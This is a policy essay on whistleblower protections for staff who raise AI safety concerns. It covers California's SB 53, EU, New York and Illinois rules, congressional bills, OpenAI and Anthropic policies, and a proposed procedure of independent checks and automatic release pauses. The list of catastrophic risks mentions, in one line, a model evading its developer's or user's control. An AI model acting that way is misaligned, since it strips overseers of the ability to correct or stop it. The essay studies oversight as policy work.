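A written dissent is easy to leak. Reporters obtained Peck's opinion while his appeal was pending, and the Syria message reached newspapers within days. A leak can give dissenters leverage, but it also gives senior officials a reason to show the next dissent to fewer people. The NRC limits access while a case is open, then considers releasing the file if the employee wishes, which gives employees a reason to wait.

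Outside overseers can also use the record without anyone leaking it. In September 2026 Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the NRC, asked it for every formal dissent about its current overhaul of nuclear rules, with management's response to each. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), gave the agency 15 days to respond. They could make such a specific request because the procedure had required staff and managers to write down their reasons.

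#### Boards that hear too much

Directors who receive a report of every dispute may stop reading them. Suppose a company gets 1,000 reports a year, of which ten accuse a senior executive or describe a serious hazard. If each report takes 15 minutes to read, a director would need 250 hours to read them all, and would spend nearly all of that time on matters a branch manager could settle. Reading only the ten serious reports and a random sample of 30 others would take ten hours.

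Executives can still influence what the committee sees if they have power over whoever picks out those ten. If the general counsel sorts the reports and the chief executive sets her pay, the committee may see a short and reassuring list. An outside firm that reports to the committee's chair could do the sorting instead, and directors could use the random sample to check whether the firm had missed anything.

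## Rules and company policies for AI safety concerns

In most American states, an AI researcher who believes a model is dangerous has little protection for saying so unless her employer has broken a law. California, Illinois and the European Union have rules for people in her position, and some AI companies have published policies. These rules and policies mostly determine whom she can safely tell, and few require that person to act.

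### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds in late January. By July, the evaluation group METR (2026) also listed Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers governed by SB 53 and similar laws.

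Any employee in California can report a breach of SB 53 to the government, to a superior or to a colleague with authority to correct it, and the company may not retaliate. If the company has broken no law, only a "covered employee" has protection, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The danger she reports must also be enormous. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

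- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

An OpenAI employee who foresaw the July break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, because she would have had to expect harm on that scale.

It is also unclear which employees SB 53 covers. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only part of the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although AI companies rely on both for safety testing.

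The rule on breaches is more useful to most staff than the rule on dangers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to follow it, and to make no materially false statements about it. An employee who reports that her company broke a promise in its framework is therefore reporting a breach of the law and doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and actions. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A rule like this would have put any staff reports of contamination in front of the directors at Blue Bell, where contamination findings allegedly never reached the board.

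SB 53 doesn't require an investigator who is independent of the executives, and it doesn't require directors to answer the reports they receive. The company's duty to share reports with officers and directors doesn't cover an officer or director whom the employee accuses, but this section of the law doesn't forbid the company from showing that person the report.

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees a lot because motive is hard to prove. The official fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, while the fine for failing to follow a safety framework can reach $1 million. LawAI points out that a large developer has more to fear from the employee's lawsuit than from the retaliation fine.

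A report to California's attorney general may also result in no action, since he has no clear mandate to intervene when the company has broken no law. From January 2027 he must publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. That should give outsiders a first idea of how many AI safety concerns reach a regulator.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

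The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders and non-executive directors. Organisations with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A worker can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent.

Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those duties and accepts reports directly through an online tool. But METR notes that the directive protects only workers whose contracts fall under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco can send evidence to the AI Office, but the directive will not stop her employer from firing her for it. Google DeepMind's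 staff in London rely on a 1998 British law that protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Accounts of its whistleblower provisions conflict. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed them before passing the bill, while AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists employee protections in the version signed in March 2026. Either way, researchers in New York are better protected than those in California because, according to LawAI, the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

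Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and copies much of California's approach. It also amends the state's general whistleblower law. METR thinks the amendment may protect people who go to the press, because it doesn't name who may receive a report. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. The auditor will not judge whether the models are safe.

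### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It is unclear whether the amendment survived. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far, mainly because it covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security without requiring a minimum number of deaths.

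The bill would protect former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. Someone who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it made no final decision within 180 days, sue in federal court before a jury. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive them or force the dispute into private arbitration.

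The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. On a strict reading, this could leave the first employee to notice a danger unprotected, because no one has yet failed to respond to it. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from two groups that work on whistleblowing and AI risk, recommends deleting the phrase.

A different draft bill, the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, could weaken existing protection. It contains its own whistleblower provisions but would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Californians could lose its anonymous channel and quarterly reports to directors unless Congress kept or replaced them.

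More proposals followed in the autumn. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, largely because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The loss of one researcher gave Coxon little leverage over Anthropic, but his resignation apparently influenced legislators. Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes Senate talks about making AI companies demonstrate that they take reasonable precautions. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

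In October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes a proposal the New York City Council was considering, closer to the False Claims Act, to pay whistleblowers part of the fines that authorities recover from AI companies.

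### What the companies promise

OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, invites staff to report anything that might break a law or company policy, or create a serious health or safety risk to customers, society or OpenAI. Staff can report anonymously, and the company forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith.

Under the earlier arrangements, reports went to teams including Legal and Compliance. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that the same lawyers would have to defend the company against the complaint. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a campaign group founded in Berlin, welcomed OpenAI's new policy for giving the compliance team the central role and for treating AI safety concerns as a separate category. The policy's examples of these concerns include gaps in testing and breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's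 rules for dangerous capabilities. Subject experts and senior leaders review the concerns, and the board's Safety and Security Committee might also review them. AIWI could not tell whether the experts would come from outside the company.

Anthropic had taken similar steps shortly before OpenAI, according to The Information. Its clearest public commitments are in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safety measures for increasingly capable models. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee. Anthropic promised a way to take reports about the officer to a director.

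Google DeepMind had no public policy in November 2025, as Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) noted.

| | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2024 scaling policy | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a concern | Managers, compliance or an anonymous line | The Responsible Scaling Officer | No public policy |
| Do independent overseers see it unedited? | Possibly the safety committee, with no guarantee | A director, if it concerns the officer; no stated route to the trustees | No public commitment |
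| Who investigates | Compliance, with subject experts | Anthropic | No public commitment |
| Is a reply due? | Yes, within set times | Not promised | No public commitment |
| Does a concern pause a release? | Not automatically | Not automatically | No public commitment |

SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly reports apply on top of these policies at any company large enough to qualify.

A published policy doesn't necessarily protect many people. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which predates the 2026 updates, gave the three companies overall scores between 4.7 and 4.9. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy accessible but only 3 for the range of people it protected, while Anthropic scored 0 for accessibility and 10 for range. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an undated comparison, lists no company that publishes what happened to the concerns it received.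 Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a well-written policy has ever changed a decision.

### Telling an outside evaluator

Groups such as METR have the skills to judge whether an AI company tested a model properly, but employees who send them evidence without permission probably have no legal protection, an issue that came up after OpenAI's October dismissals. Employees are safer reporting to the attorney general, but LawAI says that his office still needs access to specialised AI expertise. The law therefore discourages employees from giving evidence to many of the people best able to check it.

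Trade-secret law has the same effect. Since 2016, a federal statute has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of law. The statute doesn't cover disclosures to an evaluator, or disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators who report a danger or help a government investigation. The federal bill would cover independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. So an evaluator whose salary comes from a separate non-profit might have no claim against the AI company that denied her access.

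Evaluators' access also depends on the company's consent. Carson (2026), an advocate of stricter regulation, points out in *The people building the most powerful AI* that OpenAI set the timing and scope of METR and Redwood's investigation. Anthropic has since joined OpenAI in promising evaluators ongoing access. That would help, but evaluators who can lose their access have a reason to avoid annoying the company, which is an ordinary form of capture.

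Illinois's audit rules offer a better model for handling secrets. The company must give its auditor all reasonably necessary material, but it can require the auditor to work on its premises, accept limits on copying and sign a confidentiality agreement. A company could adopt the same terms for evaluators now and state in writing which employees may send them which material. The written policy would also prevent disputes about whether an employee had permission.

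### A skipped test under the current rules

Suppose a company in San Francisco has promised in its published framework to test every model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Ten days before a launch, a safety researcher finds logs showing that her colleagues ran the test only on an earlier version, before training the model further.

Her evidence shows only that the company doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, so she may struggle to claim protection for reporting a "specific and substantial danger". She can't clearly report a breach either, because the company still has ten days to run the test. If the company launches the model without the test, she can report a broken promise and SB 53 protects her whatever her job, but by then the public has the model. A court might protect an earlier report if executives had plainly decided to skip the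 test, but she would have to make it without knowing whether the court would protect her.

An employee with a safety concern would normally start with her manager, who may be responsible for meeting the launch date. If she uses the anonymous channel instead, she needs only a good-faith belief to file a report, but she must meet the stricter "reasonable cause" standard to be protected from retaliation. She may soon be identified if only five people have access to the logs her report relies on.

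The company then investigates itself. Its first monthly update could arrive about three weeks after the launch, and the directors might not see her report for up to three months. She could also go to the attorney general, but he has no deadline for acting. He could later seek up to $1 million for the broken promise, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as large. An auditor in Illinois might find the missing test in 2028.

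A conscientious manager can still order the test that afternoon. But if a manager refuses, no current rule requires anyone independent to look at the logs before the launch.

### A stronger design

A company could adopt most of the following procedure without a new law. The deadlines are illustrative.

The researcher first writes a claim of one or two pages that quotes the promise, attaches the log entries, names the version due for release, and states what evidence would prove her wrong. This is useful mainly because executives are often right. If another team ran the test on a different system, somebody can produce the record within an hour. Her reputation also matters less, because the log entries are the same whoever found them.

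Independent directors who had no part in approving the launch receive the claim the same day. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter could be one recipient, since he chairs the safety committee but doesn't sit on the company's board. Executives get a copy and can add a reply, but they can't edit the claim or hold it back. This deals with information asymmetry because the directors no longer depend on management to learn that the problem exists. To keep the volume manageable, only claims that cite a written safety commitment or a serious danger would take this route.

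The directors then pick a checker from a list they drew up before any dispute arose. Five working days should be enough for a question about records. A dispute about whether a test was good enough needs longer, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before a release. The check narrows the gap between what executives know and what directors know, and executives have less chance to sway the checker if they have no say in who gets the work. After a few dozen cases, the results would also show how often the executives had been right, which outsiders almost never know.

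The directors answer the researcher in writing within three working days of the checker's report. The answer states what the checker found, what the directors have decided and why, and they keep a copy that a regulator can demand. Having to give written reasons makes it harder for directors to quietly defend a launch plan to protect their reputations because they praised it last month. Some directors will dislike this requirement because a shareholder's lawyer could later quote the document. A cautious legal department could also reduce the reasons to a few empty sentences.

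The most important step is for the board to adopt a rule months in advance. If the checker confirms that the test is missing, or hasn't finished checking by the launch date, the release waits until somebody runs the test. The pause lapses after 15 working days unless the directors renew it, and they can lift it earlier only by a recorded vote with reasons. This addresses both capture and reputational commitment, because directors adopt the rule before they know whose launch it will delay, and a friend of the chief executive doesn't have to vote against him for the pause to begin but would have to vote openly to end it early.

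As with the product recall, a pause can be worth its cost even when the model is probably safe. If each day of delay costs $10 million, a five-day test costs $50 million. If the test would prevent $1 billion of damage from a dangerous model, the pause is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. For $10 billion of damage, the threshold is 0.5%.

Finally, for a year after a researcher raises an alarm, the company can't dismiss her or cut her pay until someone independent of her managers has reviewed the reasons. The reviewer compares her treatment with that of colleagues who did similar things. If she appears to be a security risk, the company can suspend her access immediately while continuing to pay her. This step addresses capture among executives, who may owe their jobs to the person she embarrassed, and it also helps a company that has a genuine reason to dismiss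 her. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An independent review before the dismissal would have given outsiders some basis for believing one side or the other.

Some of these steps have a record elsewhere, but nobody has tried the whole procedure at an AI company.

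| Step | Closest precedent | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Written claim | Nuclear regulator's dissent procedure | Whether it improves AI safety warnings |
| Direct delivery | Complaints to audit committees | Whether directors act on technical alarms |
| Outside check in days | METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI, after the break-in | A check against a launch deadline |
| Reasoned answer | Nuclear regulator's written decisions | Whether giving reasons changes the outcome |
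| Automatic pause | Toyota's cord for stopping the assembly line | Nearly everything, including how executives would adapt |
| Review before dismissal | SB 53's burden of proof, which courts apply afterwards | Whether it deters retaliation |

### Trade secrets and security

According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, since each additional person who sees a model's design might leak it. A similar worry arose in June 2026 over a proposed AI incident-reporting scheme at the Defense Department. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, from the law firm Wiley, warned that contractors might hesitate to share unfinished models if the scheme subjected them to broad reporting of vulnerabilities.

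The procedure above needs much less disclosure than that. In the example, the checker needs a few logs and the text of the framework, not the model's design, and can read them at the company's office under a confidentiality agreement. A company that refuses even this is asking its directors to accept the executives' word on the point in dispute. Concerns about the design itself are harder to check and may require a government examiner with a security clearance.

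### Delay while rivals move ahead

A company that pauses may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and the rival's model may be less safe. But the company in the example can avoid a delay by running the test it promised, and a competitor in California also has to follow its own framework.

The procedure could also lead companies to promise less. If a broken promise stops a launch, lawyers will advise executives to replace "we will test every model" with "we will test models where appropriate". SB 53 already gives companies some reason to do this by making their frameworks binding. It also requires them to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a company weakens its promises. Minimum tests set by law for all companies would be a stronger remedy, because no company could avoid the pause by promising less.

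### False alarms

Staff who oppose a launch for reasons other than safety might file a safety claim the night before. Too many false claims could make directors less responsive, as happened with the prosecutors in the Hamburg experiment. An AI company could protect everyone who reports honestly but pause a release only over a documented breach of a written commitment. It could also refuse a second pause over the same commitment unless the researcher has new evidence.

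Some pauses would still be mistakes. If staff raise six such alarms a year, five are wrong, and each takes two working days to check, the mistaken alarms will delay work by at most ten working days. That is tolerable for questions about records. Disagreements about whether a test was rigorous enough would cause much longer delays, because each check might take a month and two competent engineers could still disagree. Automatic pauses are therefore unsuitable for those alarms, and directors would have to decide them case by case.

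### A veto for unelected staff

Under this procedure, a researcher can start a check on a product that the company's leaders have approved, but she has no vote on the result. Critics could reasonably ask why one person should be able to stop the product, but the company wrote the commitment, and its directors chose the condition for a pause and can end it. Toyota's assembly workers have long been able to stop the production line over a defect without taking control of the company, although most of those stops last minutes, not weeks.

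Some power still shifts, much of it to the checker. A slow checker delays the launch, and one that shares the researcher's outlook will tend to decide borderline cases in her favor. A shared outlook is a real possibility because the circle of AI safety experts is small. Directors could rotate the work among several firms and have one of them recheck a sample of another's cases.

The public would not have elected the directors who make the final decision, either. OpenAI's directors must at least set profit aside on safety questions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over the restructuring, considers this duty the most important concession the attorneys general obtained. A company whose directors also answer to shareholders for profits would find it harder to justify letting them, rather than a regulator, decide when to lift the pause.
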